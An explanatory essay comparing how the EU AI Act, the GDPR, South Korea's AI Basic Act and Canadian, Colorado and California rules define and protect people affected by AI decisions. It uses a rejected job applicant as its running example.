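# Who Counts as an Affected Person Under AI Regulation, and Why It Matters

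## The people around an AI decision, and what a legal definition does

In AI regulation, an affected person is anyone affected by an AI system's output or use, such as a patient, loan applicant or job seeker, whether or not they use the system themselves. Rules protecting people in this position predate AI laws. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, already covered some automated decisions about individuals. Newer rules that deal with AI directly use different words for the people they protect: "affected persons" in the EU AI Act, "consumers" in US states, mostly "users" in South Korea, and "clients" in a directive that binds Canada's federal departments. Each term covers some people and excludes others, so the same rejection can give someone a legal claim in one place and none in another.

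General AI laws are still uncommon. The EU, South Korea and Vietnam each have one that applies across sectors, according to Park's *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026), while the UK, Japan and the US federal government adapt existing rules sector by sector. Canada proposed a general law, but the bill lapsed when Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025. Canada's directive covers only the federal government's own decisions.

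### One rejected applicant

A hiring case adapted from Park shows the differences, and the later sections return to it. Company A builds software that scores job applications. Company B resells it to Employer C, which uses it to fill a vacancy. Applicant D sends C a CV, the software gives it a low score, and C turns D down. A and B have never heard of D, who did not buy or operate the software, never agreed to its use and may not know that it exists.

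Under the EU AI Act, A is the provider, whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name or trademark, whether or not they charge for it. B is a distributor, someone further along the supply chain who makes the system available in the EU. C is the deployer, a person or body using an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces these definitions from Article 3 with the latest changes marked. The act groups A, B and C as "operators". D, the affected person, is outside that group and has no duties under the act.

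These roles depend on what each party does, so they can change. If C's own engineers wrote the scoring software for C's use, C would be both provider and deployer. If B sold A's software under B's own brand, B would become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. D remains the affected person whoever wrote the code, though the company D has to deal with may change.

"User" is the word most likely to mislead. In ordinary speech, the user is C's recruiter, the person at the screen. South Korea's AI Basic Act defines a user as a person who receives AI products or services, in the wording given by NYCU, a university in Taiwan. Park explains that government guidelines put C in that position, so the act's main protections go to the employer. The act also defines an "affected person" as someone whose life, physical safety and fundamental rights an AI product or service significantly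 affects. But Park finds only one provision in the act, on impact assessments, that serves this group, and the definition does little for D without a duty attached to it.

Under the GDPR, D is also a data subject, because the CV contains information about D. C is the controller, the body that decides why and how to process that information.

### Five questions before D can act

Whether D can do anything about the rejection depends on five questions.

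1. Does D belong to the class of people whom the law protects?
2. Does A, B or C owe D a duty?
3. Does the law cover this kind of decision?
4. What, if anything, may D demand?
5. Who can enforce the duty?

D needs a favourable answer to every one of them. Four out of five leaves D where "none" would.

Whether a law protects D can depend on where D is or lives. The EU AI Act applies to "affected persons that are located in the Union". It also binds providers and deployers elsewhere when someone uses the system's output in the EU, so it covers an American employer that uses AI to screen candidates for a job in Paris. It is less clear whether the Act protects a candidate who applies for that job from Toronto. Colorado and California protect their own residents. D's role can matter too, because some US state consumer laws don't protect people who are applying for work.

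Finding someone who owes D a duty can be hard. In November 2026, 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reported for ZDNet Korea on a warning by Kang Ji-won, a lawyer in Seoul. The Korean act regulates businesses that provide AI, or that provide products and services using it. Kang described a lender that builds its own AI to assess loan applications. Because the lender provides customers with loans and keeps the AI inside the company, it could argue that it provides no AI and need not tell applicants that software assessed them. Kang did not endorse this reading, and wanted the government to clarify the law so that no company could rely on it. C could make the same argument if it built its own hiring tool. California's rules bind only businesses that the state's privacy act already covers, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC*, so a small enough employer may owe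 D nothing.

Most laws on automated decisions cover hiring, but whether they cover a particular rejection can depend on how automated it was. South Korea's strictest rules apply to "high-impact AI", which includes employment assessments, according to the translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). Guidelines from the Ministry of Science and ICT narrow that entry to fully automated hiring, according to Park. If C's recruiter looked at D's low score, agreed with it and sent the rejection, the Korean guidelines would probably exclude that decision. Colorado's new act has a lower threshold. A tool need only "materially influence" a consequential decision, the state's term for a decision on matters such as work, housing or credit, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by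 Narrower Statute* (2026). A recruiter who relied on the score would struggle to argue that it had no material influence.

D's rights can range from receiving a notice to getting a new decision. Colorado's act lets consumers request their personal data and correct factual errors, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. That helps D if the software misread the dates on the CV. If the software read the CV correctly but gave it a low score, D has nothing to correct and needs reasons, or a person willing to look again. A law can grant any one of these rights without the others.

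Last, somebody must have the power to enforce the duty and be prepared to use it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* explains that the South Korean ministry can investigate, order a company to correct a breach and impose fines of up to 30 million won, roughly 20,000 US dollars. But the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* reports that the ministry is putting off investigations and fines for at least a year, apart from exceptional cases such as loss of life or human-rights violations. An ordinary rejected job application is unlikely to count as exceptional.

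Colorado may also enforce its rules lightly at first. The state's attorney general has promised to concentrate initially on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the promise does not bind the attorney general and gives businesses nothing firm to plan around. The Chamber wants a formal grace period. D has the opposite worry, because the state might not act for some time against an employer that broke the rules through carelessness.

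If the answer to any of the five questions is no, that ends the matter only under the law being considered. The EU AI Act leaves the GDPR and consumer protection law in place, and it allows member states to keep or introduce rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers. An applicant in Paris can therefore ask the same questions under at least two laws, the AI Act and the GDPR. Discrimination law may offer another route, whether or not anyone used AI.

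### Constraints on companies and rights for people

Some rules protect D by constraining A, B and C, and give D no part in the process. Article 34 of the Korean act, for example, requires businesses that provide high-impact AI to have a risk management plan, a plan for explaining results, a user protection plan, human oversight and records of all this. The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are largely similar. A company has to meet such requirements before any particular applicant comes along, so D benefits without anyone needing to know who D is. Park compares such rules with environmental law, which protects everyone a dangerous product may harm, whether or not they are customers. The weakness is that D depends on the regulator. While the Korean ministry holds back its investigations, D cannot demand to see the risk management plan.

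Other rules give people rights they can invoke themselves: to be told, to see their data, and to have a decision explained or reviewed. These rights require D to act. As 김 reported, Kang said of the Korean lender that applicants have to know AI was used before they can challenge the result or ask for redress. A right to contest therefore helps very little without a duty to notify. Even when notified, many applicants will move on to the next vacancy, because a complaint takes time and rarely leads to a job.

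Colorado has swapped much of one approach for the other. Its 2026 act replaced a 2024 law that never took effect, and an article in the National Law Review describes the change as a move from comprehensive risk assessment and governance of algorithmic discrimination to transparency, notice and consumer recourse. The change has a drawback for applicants like D. Suppose A's software marks down older candidates. A comparison of several thousand scores would reveal the pattern, and a duty to assess risk can force a company to make that comparison. D has a right to see D's own file, but the pattern would be almost invisible there. However, an assessment that finds no general bias does not help an applicant whose CV the software happened to misread.

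A law's definition of the people it protects determines who can use any rights it grants and whose interests companies must consider in any duties to test and monitor a system. For example, the developer of a hiring tool who is told to protect "users" will check whether employers can operate it safely, but a duty to protect "affected persons" means the developer has to consider what happens to the applicants.

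### Six laws and their dates

The table sets out the laws that the following sections compare.

| Law | Protected class | Who owes the duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as amended by Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 | Affected persons located in the EU | Mainly providers and deployers; lighter duties for distributors | Amendment in force since 27 July 2026; high-risk duties for Annex III uses, such as hiring, start on 2 December 2027 |
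| GDPR (EU) | Data subjects | Controllers and, for some duties, the processors who handle data for them | Applicable since 25 May 2018; amendments proposed in November 2025, under negotiation in summer 2026 |
| AI Basic Act (South Korea) | Users; affected persons for impact assessments | "AI business operators" | In force since 22 January 2026; most investigations and fines on hold for at least a year |
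| Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada) | Clients, both individuals and businesses | Federal departments and agencies | In effect since 1 April 2019 |
| SB 26-189 (Colorado) | Consumers | Chiefly companies that use automated tools in consequential decisions | Signed on 14 May 2026; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Automated-decision rules under the California Consumer Privacy Act | Consumers (California residents) | Businesses that the privacy act covers | Final; duties start on 1 January 2027 |

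The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk uses in Annex III, which include hiring tools, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The amending regulation moved them to 2 December 2027, so guides written before the summer of 2026 usually give the wrong date for hiring tools. It also moved the duties for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* give these dates. White & Case adds that the delay concerns only Chapter III of the act, which contains the high-risk duties. The act's first prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, and most of its transparency rules since 2 August 2026. If C rejects D this month, C is already subject to parts of the act but does not yet owe the duties that Chapter III will place on employers using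 high-risk tools.

Colorado's act covers consequential decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine warned that a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI might delay the start, but on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as the start date for both Colorado and California. The attorney general's detailed rules were an interim draft when the state held a hearing on them on 26 October, and Crenshaw expected the final version only shortly before the act takes effect.

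South Korea may change its definition. The presidential council on AI strategy has told the ministry to amend the act so that it protects the "affected person" in place of the "user", Park reports. In September, *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다* (이, 2026) reported that a working group had started to draft amendments article by article, and that the ministry planned to pursue the changes in the fourth quarter. The drafters were considering several versions of the text on the most disputed points.

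## Affected persons and data subjects in European law

South Korea's AI Basic Act defines an affected person but makes little use of the term. The EU AI Act lists "affected persons that are located in the Union" among those to whom it applies (Article 2(1)(g)) and gives some of them a right to an explanation (Article 86), but no article defines them. The term is not among the 70 definitions in Article 3. The July 2026 amendment added definitions of two sizes of company but not of affected persons, as the marked-up text from Osborne Clarke shows.

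For most people the gap makes no difference. If D and Employer C are both in Paris, D is an affected person on any reading. Doubt arises in less ordinary cases, such as those of a small company, a tourist or a visa applicant on another continent. A court would start from the ordinary meaning of the words, their context and the act's purpose. It could also consult the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law. But *Enlightenment 4.0* (Hospes, Müller and colleagues, 2025), a report for Austria's social affairs ministry, cites rulings of the EU's Court of Justice that a recital can clarify an article but cannot override it.

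### The definition that Parliament proposed

The scope clause of the European Commission's April 2021 draft did not mention affected persons. It covered providers and "users", the draft's word for deployers. Hospes and colleagues describe the early act as a product safety law, similar to the EU's rules on medical devices, and credit Parliament with most of the rights for individuals that were added later. A product safety law can protect people without naming them, because it regulates those who make and sell the product.

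Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023. The version on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, defines an affected person as any "natural person or group of persons" who is "subject to or otherwise affected by" an AI system. A natural person is a human being, as opposed to a company. Parliament also wrote a scope clause that used this definition but covered affected persons only if they were in the Union, the system had harmed their "health, safety or fundamental rights", and the system had been put on the market or into service in the Union.

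The definition covered nearly everyone, but the scope clause covered only people who had been adversely affected. Suppose the software had ranked D first and C had hired D. D would have met the definition, as a person subject to the system, but would have been outside the act's scope.

Parliament's amendments did not define "group". Software can sort people into clusters that its makers never named and whose members do not know they have been grouped, and the amendments did not specify who could speak for such a group.

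The Council, which represents the member states' governments, had agreed its own version in December 2022 with no equivalent of either provision. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a negotiating table dated 24 November, shows the definition disappearing. It sets the three institutions' texts beside a draft agreement, which is blank in the row for Parliament's definition. The row is green, the colour for points that negotiators had settled and only needed to confirm. A blank green cell alone is weak evidence that a definition was dropped, since the row with the heading of Article 3 has one too. But the table has the same blank beside Parliament's definitions of "significant risk" and "large training runs", and neither of those became law.

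The scope clause in the same table still referred to affected persons "as defined in Article 3(8a)", the definition the negotiators were dropping. They fixed this in the following weeks. Schoenherr's *AI Act draft status 21 January 2024* (2024), a law firm's copy of the text after the political deal, has the clause in its final eight-word form, without the cross-reference or the conditions about harm and the EU market.

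Neither of the Council's covering notes gives a reason for the lack of a general definition of affected persons. The November note lists twelve topics for political decision, and affected persons are not among them. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a note of 26 January on the final compromise, explains only the national security changes to the scope clause, and its section on definitions covers only "AI system". Perhaps the negotiators thought a general definition unnecessary because each right in the act has its own conditions. Reluctance to protect groups is a less convincing explanation, since the final act mentions groups in its rules on impact assessments.

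The surviving clause is worded more broadly than Parliament's, and the successful D now falls within it. But this may not help a person unless the act also binds someone else, such as the system's deployer. If a student in Lyon applies for a summer job in New York and the employer's software rejects her, she is an affected person located in the Union. But the employer is American and uses the software's output in New York, so the act's rules for deployers probably do not apply to it.

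### Decided about, assessed or harmed

The act's provisions also differ in which people they concern. Suppose that Employer C is a hospital and uses A's software to hire nurses.

Article 86 covers the narrowest class, affected persons "subject to a decision". D belongs to this class because C relied on the score when it turned D down.

Article 4 of the AI Act requires providers and deployers, when training staff to use AI, to consider the people "on whom the AI systems are to be used". This group is wider than the people subject to a decision. It includes, for example, a candidate whose CV the software scored but who withdrew before the employer decided anything.

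Other provisions concern anyone who is harmed. Article 5(1)(a) bans certain manipulative systems if they are likely to cause significant harm to the person they manipulate or to "another person". The definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49) includes the death of "a person", whether or not that person had any dealings with the system. In this widest sense, a patient is affected if hiring software gives an incompetent nurse a high score, an employer hires the nurse and the nurse injures the patient, even though the employer never used the software on the patient.

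Parliament's definition would have covered all of these people, the candidates as "subject to" the system and the patient as "otherwise affected". Article 2(1)(g) should probably be read as broadly, because excluding people whom later articles protect would defeat those articles. A broad reading would not lead to a flood of claims either. The patient could be an affected person and still have no claim to an explanation, because no decision was made about the patient.

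EU institutions have not used the term consistently. The Commission's draft for the 2026 amendment, which the European Parliament (2026) reproduced next to its own changes, has a recital on "providers, deployers and other affected persons". Taken literally, that makes A and C affected persons, which can hardly be right. Article 3(56), which defines AI literacy, lists the three separately. It covers the knowledge that lets all three "make an informed deployment of AI systems", although D deploys nothing. Article 4 doesn't require anyone to teach D about AI, since its training duty covers staff and others who operate systems on a company's behalf.

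The act also defines "subject" narrowly, in Article 3(58), as a human being who takes part in testing an AI system in real-world conditions. If A tried out an unfinished version of its software on real job applicants under the act's testing rules, those applicants would be subjects, and A would normally need their informed consent. Police tests can be an exception where asking for consent would make the test impossible. D, by contrast, is "subject to" a decision in the everyday sense and did not consent to anything. The Council's January 2024 note confuses the two terms when it attributes the subjects' right to have their data deleted after a test to "affected persons".

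All these classes depend on there being an AI system. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which do not bind the courts, explain what counts as one. Hospes and colleagues understand them to exclude simple methods such as linear and logistic regression, which estimate an outcome by adding up weighted factors. Lenders have used logistic regression to score borrowers for decades. On that reading, a borrower rejected because of such a score is not an affected person under the act, while a borrower rejected by a neural network on the same facts is.

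### Whether a company can be an affected person

Article 86 uses the word "person" rather than "natural person", and in law "person" often includes companies. Hospes and colleagues describe the dispute among German-language commentators over whether companies are covered, and cautiously support including them.

The case for counting companies as affected persons under Article 86 rests partly on wording. Other articles, such as the one requiring deployers to tell people about high-risk systems, refer expressly to "natural persons", so the broader word in Article 86 may be deliberate. During the negotiations, legislators narrowed a neighbouring provision on impact assessments to natural persons but did not do the same to Article 86. Companies can also suffer legal effects and hold some fundamental rights. Excluding them may be unfair too. A baker who trades under her own name and a baker who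 has set up a one-woman company may need the same loan from the same bank, and it seems arbitrary to give only one of them an explanation.

Commentators on the other side, including the German scholar Hartmann, point to Article 85, which gives the right to complain to "any natural or legal person". This shows, they argue, that the legislators named companies when they had them in mind. Parliament's abandoned definition covered only human beings and groups of them. Parliament left companies out of it knowingly, since a recital on complaints in the same 2023 amendments does name legal persons.

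The baker's loan is also a weaker example than it looks, because Article 86 applies only to uses that Annex III lists as high-risk, and the entry on credit scoring covers the creditworthiness of natural persons. The incorporated baker's loan would therefore fall outside Article 86 even if a court accepted that companies are affected persons. Hospes and colleagues acknowledge that most Annex III entries are limited to natural persons. They mention point 8 as a possible exception. It includes AI that helps courts apply the law, and a company can be a party to a lawsuit. They also note that the Commission can amend the annex.

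They advise businesses to assume that companies are covered, because the Court of Justice tends to interpret EU rights in ways that make them effective. This is sensible advice, since explaining a decision to a company that had no right to an explanation is a small burden. It is less reliable as a prediction, because the drafting history and the annex both favour limiting the right to human beings. A company that wants to rely on Article 86 should expect its claim to be contested.

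### Residence, presence and the visa applicant

"Located in the Union" could mean that a person lives there or is only present there. Hospes and colleagues, following the commentator Wendehorst, read "located" as habitual residence for deployers who are individuals. If the word has the same meaning in Article 2(1)(g), that provision covers only affected persons who live in the EU.

The drafting history gives this some support. The Council of the EU's 2023 table shows that the governments wanted the phrase "physically present or established" for providers and deployers. The negotiators chose "established" or "located" instead, which might mean they wanted something other than presence. But "located" was already in the Commission's original draft, so they may simply have kept the older word.

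A residence test for affected persons would produce strange results. If police in Rome used facial recognition and mistook an American tourist for a suspect, the test would exclude her, even though she was in the Union when the harm occurred and the act has detailed rules on that technology. It could also exclude asylum seekers who have just arrived, although Annex III lists the AI that authorities use on them.

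The GDPR has a comparable phrase, "data subjects who are in the Union", which applies when the organisation handling the data is outside the EU. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, interprets it as referring to where people are at the time, whatever their nationality or residence. This is also the better way to read the AI Act's phrase.

Article 2 does not say at what point a person must be in the Union. D might apply from Paris, move to London and receive the rejection there. A sensible court would probably not let C escape its duties just because D had moved.

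It is harder to say whether a visa applicant abroad is an affected person "located in the Union". Annex III lists AI that helps public authorities to examine visa applications. Suppose a woman in Dakar applies at the French consulate, and the French ministry uses such a system to assess her. The ministry is a deployer established in the Union, so it must meet the act's duties for deployers. But the woman lives in Senegal and is there when she applies. Applying at the consulate does not place her in the Union, because consular premises remain part of the host country's territory, even though the host's police may not enter them freely.

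However, most people who need a visa to enter the EU apply from outside it. If the location clause excludes them, the right to an explanation is of almost no use for one of the purposes the legislators listed. Article 86 refers to "any affected person" without repeating the location condition, so a court could treat Article 2(1)(g) as only one way of coming under the act and hold that people judged by an EU deployer are covered because the deployer is.

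The negotiating texts provide little evidence about applicants. According to EUR-Lex, Parliament wanted the act to apply to providers and deployers abroad in places where a member state's law applies under public international law. The GDPR has a similar rule and gives embassies and consulates as the example. The negotiators removed Parliament's version, but it concerned the organisations that supply and use AI, and the act covers the French ministry without it.

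The safest conclusion is that the applicant benefits from the duties the act places on the ministry, such as human oversight, but cannot count on any right that belongs to affected persons alone. The candidate in Toronto who applies for a job in Paris is in the same position. The residence test could help a few people whom a presence test would leave out, such as an engineer who lives in Berlin, loses her residence papers on a visit to Dakar and has to apply for a visa to return.

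### The data subject

Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person" and calls that person the data subject.

"Any information" includes opinions, predictions and mistakes as well as facts. D's low score is personal data even if it is wrong.

"Relating to" covers more than information that describes someone. In 2017 the Court of Justice decided the case of Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland who had failed an exam and wanted to see his script. The court held that information relates to a person if it is linked to them by its content, purpose or effect. Both Nowak's answers and the examiner's comments on them were therefore his personal data. A recruiter's note on D's CV would be D's personal data for the same reason.

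A person is "identifiable" if somebody could work out who they are by means reasonably likely to be used. A customer number or a trail of phone locations can be enough without a name. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to add that information does not become personal data for one organisation merely because another could identify the person. If A stored CVs under code numbers and only C held the list of names, A could then argue more easily that D was not its data subject.

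Companies and the dead are not data subjects under the GDPR. Hospes and colleagues rely on the exclusion of companies when they argue that the AI Act should do more. A person's location matters less than it does under the AI Act. An organisation established in the EU owes its duties to data subjects anywhere in the world, so the candidate in Toronto and the visa applicant in Dakar have full data subject rights against the Paris employer and the French ministry respectively.

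| | Affected person (EU AI Act) | Data subject (GDPR) |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | None in the act | Article 4(1) |
| What brings someone in | The use or output of an AI system has an effect on them | An organisation processes information relating to them |
| Must the technology be AI? | Yes | No |
| Companies | Disputed | Excluded |
| People outside the EU | Doubtful | Protected if the organisation is established in the EU |

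Most people whom an AI system judges are both affected persons and data subjects, because a system can hardly score someone without information about them. Having both sets of rights can be useful because they support each other. Hospes and colleagues give the example of a mobile phone company that buys a credit score from an agency and refuses a customer. The customer may not know which agency calculated the score, but can use a data subject's right of access to find out, and can then ask the agency for an explanation as an affected person.

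The classes come apart when the person who bears the effect is not the person whose data the system uses.

### A person judged from other people's data

Suppose A's software gives D a low score because earlier recruits from D's college tended to leave within a year. D bears the effect and is plainly an affected person. D is also a data subject, but only with respect to the CV and the score, because the data on the earlier recruits' careers relate to those recruits.

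This division limits what the GDPR can do for D. D can ask for a copy of the CV and the score and can correct an error in either. But D did go to that college, so there is nothing to correct, and the records that produced the pattern are about other people. D needs an explanation of the decision to learn why the college counted against them. The GDPR requires one only for certain automated decisions, defined in Article 22. The Court of Justice interpreted that category broadly in its SCHUFA ruling on credit scores.

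Under the reasoning in Nowak's case, some data about other people can also be a person's own personal data. Suppose a benefits office rejects a woman's claim because her brother has large debts. Once the office uses information about his debts to decide her claim, that information is linked to her by its purpose and effect, so she has a good argument that it is her personal data too. Her brother has privacy rights in the same information, so the office would have to weigh his interests before showing her the details. Her argument would be much weaker for the records of thousands of strangers that went into a statistical model, since no single record had a traceable effect on her.

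### A person harmed by a system that holds no data on them

Suppose the software that controls a town's water supply fails and cuts off a street. The software processes pump speeds and pressure readings but no information about the residents, so they are not data subjects and the GDPR gives them no rights in this case.

The residents are affected persons in the wide sense, and the AI Act does protect them, but almost entirely through duties on the provider and the deployer. Annex III lists AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, and Article 3(49) treats a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure as a serious incident. The residents have no right to an explanation under Article 86, because nobody made a decision about any one of them and the article expressly excludes critical infrastructure.

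Predictive policing can have the same structure. If software directs patrols to a street because of past burglary reports, officers may stop a teenage resident every week even though the software has no record of him. He becomes a data subject when an officer writes down his name, but by then the forecast has already affected him, and his file will include the stop without the forecast that led to it.

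### A person whose data trained a model that never judges them

One of the earlier recruits, whose career record A used to train the software, has long since left the profession, and no employer will ever run the software on her. She is a data subject, so A must have a lawful reason for using her record and must tell her what data it holds about her if she asks. But she is hardly an affected person, because the AI Act is concerned with what a system does once people use it, and this system does nothing to her. Parliament's phrase "otherwise affected" might have given her an argument, but a weak one, because only the training affected her.

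A person may remain a data subject after a developer deletes the training file containing her record. Under a December 2024 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, a trained model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set is insignificant. If a prompt can make the model reproduce her record, the model itself contains her data.

She could also become an affected person later. A model that generates images may have learned from her photographs without assessing her. If someone then uses it to make a sexual image of her, the output harms her directly, even if she has no account with the service and has never heard of it. In Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the July 2026 amendment, Article 5 prohibits using AI to generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent.

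The interests of the two classes can also conflict. To find out whether its software marks down applicants of a particular ethnic origin, A may need to know the origin of the people in its test data. The GDPR forbids organisations to process such sensitive information unless an exception applies. Article 4a, also added by the July amendment, allows providers of high-risk systems to use it where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. It must keep the information from other parties, delete it once it has corrected the bias and record why it needed it.

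The former recruit bears the risk that her sensitive data will leak, while future applicants like D benefit from a fairer score. Article 4a extends the permission, on the same conditions, to deployers such as C and to providers of systems outside the high-risk class, where the bias could harm people's health or safety, damage their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. C may therefore use the recruit's data to check for unfairness towards D, but Article 4a states that the extension creates no duty to look for bias.

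## Deployers and users: who must protect whom

D usually deals only with Employer C, so D's protection depends heavily on C's legal duties. Under the EU AI Act, C is a deployer and has duties towards D. In South Korea, the ministry's guidelines treat C as a customer whom A and B must protect.

### What makes C a deployer

C is a deployer under Article 3(4) of the AI Act because it uses the software "under its authority" and not in "a personal non-professional activity".

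C is the deployer because it has authority over the system, which its recruiter lacks. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices explain authority as responsibility for the decision to use a system and for the way people use it. The recruiter runs the software every day, but C chose it and sets the rules. Outsourcing makes the test harder to apply. If C hands the vacancy to an agency that picks its own software, the agency is the deployer. If C tells the agency which tool to use and what score counts as a pass, C probably shares the role, although the act does not explain how two deployers should divide the duties.

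Under the same guidelines, an activity is professional if it brings someone a regular income, so a self-employed translator who works with an AI tool is a deployer. This places little burden on her, because most of a deployer's duties concern high-risk systems. C does use a high-risk system, so once the high-risk rules start, it will have to follow A's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the software, monitor how it performs, and tell applicants that the software is being used. A will have to design the software so that C's staff can oversee it.

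### Why the EU dropped the word "user"

The Commission's 2021 proposal used almost the same definition for the word "user". Parliament changed the word to "deployer" in its June 2023 amendments, and the final act kept the change. This made the term clearer without changing who it covered. For example, Article 13 of the proposal required providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for "users" to interpret the output. An applicant could easily have read this as a promise to explain her score to her, when it covered only what the provider had to give the deployer.

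The old term, "user", became harder to keep after Parliament added rights for affected persons. Someone who chats with a bank's customer service bot is a user in everyday speech, but in the 2021 draft the "user" was the bank. A recital in the final act notes that a system "may affect persons other than the deployer".

### How South Korea's guidelines read the act

South Korea's act regulates two kinds of "AI business operators". A developing operator develops AI and provides it to others. A using operator "provides AI products or AI services using AI provided by a developer", in Sun Gyoo Kang's translation, which NYCU published.

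That definition combines providing and using. C clearly uses AI, and early readers equated the using operator with the EU's deployer. The Future of Privacy Forum described the two kinds of operator as effectively developers and deployers, and Kang's translation calls the second an "AI deployer". But the ministry's guidelines, published on 22 January 2026, the day the act took effect, emphasize providing. According to Park, they limit the using operator to a business that supplies others with a product or service containing AI. By that reading, they exclude companies that use AI internally to develop what they sell and companies that merely sell what an AI system has produced.

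C offers a job and does not supply AI to anyone, so it does not count as an operator. It counts as a user because it receives A's software. The lender in Kang Ji-won's example could rely on the same passage.

The table shows how each law treats the four parties. For South Korea, it assumes that C's hiring is fully automated, because the guidelines do not otherwise treat hiring as high-impact. The last column gives the reading of the Korean act that Park thinks courts should prefer.

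| Party | EU AI Act | South Korea, ministry's guidelines | South Korea, Park's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, develops the software | Provider, with most of the high-risk duties | Developing and using operator, with duties towards C | Developing operator |
| B, resells it | Distributor, with light duties | Using operator, with duties towards C | Neither kind of operator |
| C, hires with it | Deployer, with duties towards D | User, whom A and B must protect | Using operator |
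| D, applies for the job | Affected person, whom A and C must protect | Affected person, to whom nobody owes a binding duty | Affected person, but still not a "user" |

B's position differs most between the two laws. In the EU, B mainly has to check that the software carries the CE marking, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU rules, and stop supplying the software if it does not comply. The Korean guideline divides operators' duties into 23 items, which Park sets out. B, which may be a start-up that only resells other people's software, has to deal with 19 of them, and C with none.

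Suppose instead that C buys nothing from B and asks a general-purpose chatbot to rank the CVs. In the EU, C is still the deployer, and Article 25 may make it the provider too, because C has given an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. Park finds no equivalent rule in South Korea, and the guidelines leave unclear whether the developer of a general-purpose model is responsible for such uses. In October the Federation of Korean Industries, a business lobby, asked the ministry to make the company that changes the purpose responsible for managing the risk (박, 2026, *사내용 AI까지 규제?…한경협, AI기본법 19건 손질 건의*).

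The guidelines do not bind the courts. Eichen, in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, calls them interpretive and expects them to change. Park argues that "using" is a strange word for a company that develops or resells software, and that legislators who modelled their act on the EU's probably had deployers in mind. If a court agreed, C would have duties, but these would still not protect D, because the act requires notice and protection for "users", meaning people who receive an AI product or service. A borrower might qualify by receiving a lending service that runs on AI, but a rejected job applicant has received no such product or service from C.

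### The ministry's reasons and Park's reply

The act applies to every industry. If "using operator" meant anyone who uses AI at work, every clinic, shop and factory with an AI tool might have to comply. The ministry had promised "minimum necessary regulation", but a bill to postpone the act for three years had failed to win support in committee, so the ministry could reduce the burden quickly only by interpreting the existing text. The guidelines excluded ordinary employers, which left the duties with developers and resellers. Those companies know their customers but rarely deal with the public, so the guidelines made customers the people they had to protect.

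This account of the ministry's thinking comes from Park, who is not a neutral observer. He belongs to the presidential council that has ordered the act's amendment, and the council based its plan on a proposal from a subcommittee he chaired. His description of the guidelines is detailed and easy to check, but his explanation of why the ministry wrote them that way deserves more caution. He says only that the ministry's past as a telecommunications regulator "might have" added to the confusion, because phone companies have great power over their subscribers, including businesses, and a telecoms regulator learns to protect users.

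His main objection is that the law protects the wrong party. The guidelines protect users, including hospitals, railway companies and companies that run nuclear plants, but give no binding protection to patients, passengers or people living near the plants. A hospital can protect itself by contract, and often has more bargaining power than the start-up that sells it software. The guideline on duties still asks operators to try to compensate users after an incident, which a contract would normally cover. A developer that already tests its hiring software carefully for fairness to applicants has to do further work for the benefit of employers.

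He also argues that upstream companies cannot monitor a system while it is in use, respond to problems in real time or train the people who run it, as they should under the guidelines. A's software runs inside C's offices, where A may have no access. A developer that has published a model for anyone to download may not know who is using it. Under the guidelines, resellers should also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before they supply a high-impact product. B does not know which vacancies its customers will fill or how much weight they will give the scores, so it would have to base its assessment on a hypothetical employer.

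The argument about practical control is hard to answer. The argument about contracts is weaker, because it fits a large hospital better than a firm with five employees that buys software on standard terms. The Federation of Korean Industries has complained that companies using other firms' AI struggle to get the information they need, since developers only have to make an effort to supply it. It wants developers to be required to share their plans for managing risks, explaining results and protecting users, as 박 reported. That duty would help C directly and would also help D, because C can hardly explain a score it does not understand.

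Park would transfer only some duties to deployers such as C. They would have to tell affected persons that they are using AI. They would also have to assess its impact, though perhaps only public bodies would at first. He would drop most other duties that concern a system in use and rely instead on the laws of each sector, such as medical or transport law. The ministry and Park therefore agree that a general AI law should not burden every employer. They disagree about whether D should at least be able to find out from C that software assessed the application.

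### What the Korean act offers affected persons

The act states as a principle that affected persons such as D should receive clear and meaningful explanations of the main criteria and principles behind an AI system's results, but the principle does not specify which company must give them. The binding rule in Article 34 requires operators to have a plan for explaining results, and under the guidelines C is not an operator. The fines Kang lists are for failing to give notice, failing to appoint a local representative and disobeying a ministry order, not for failing to give an affected person an explanation.

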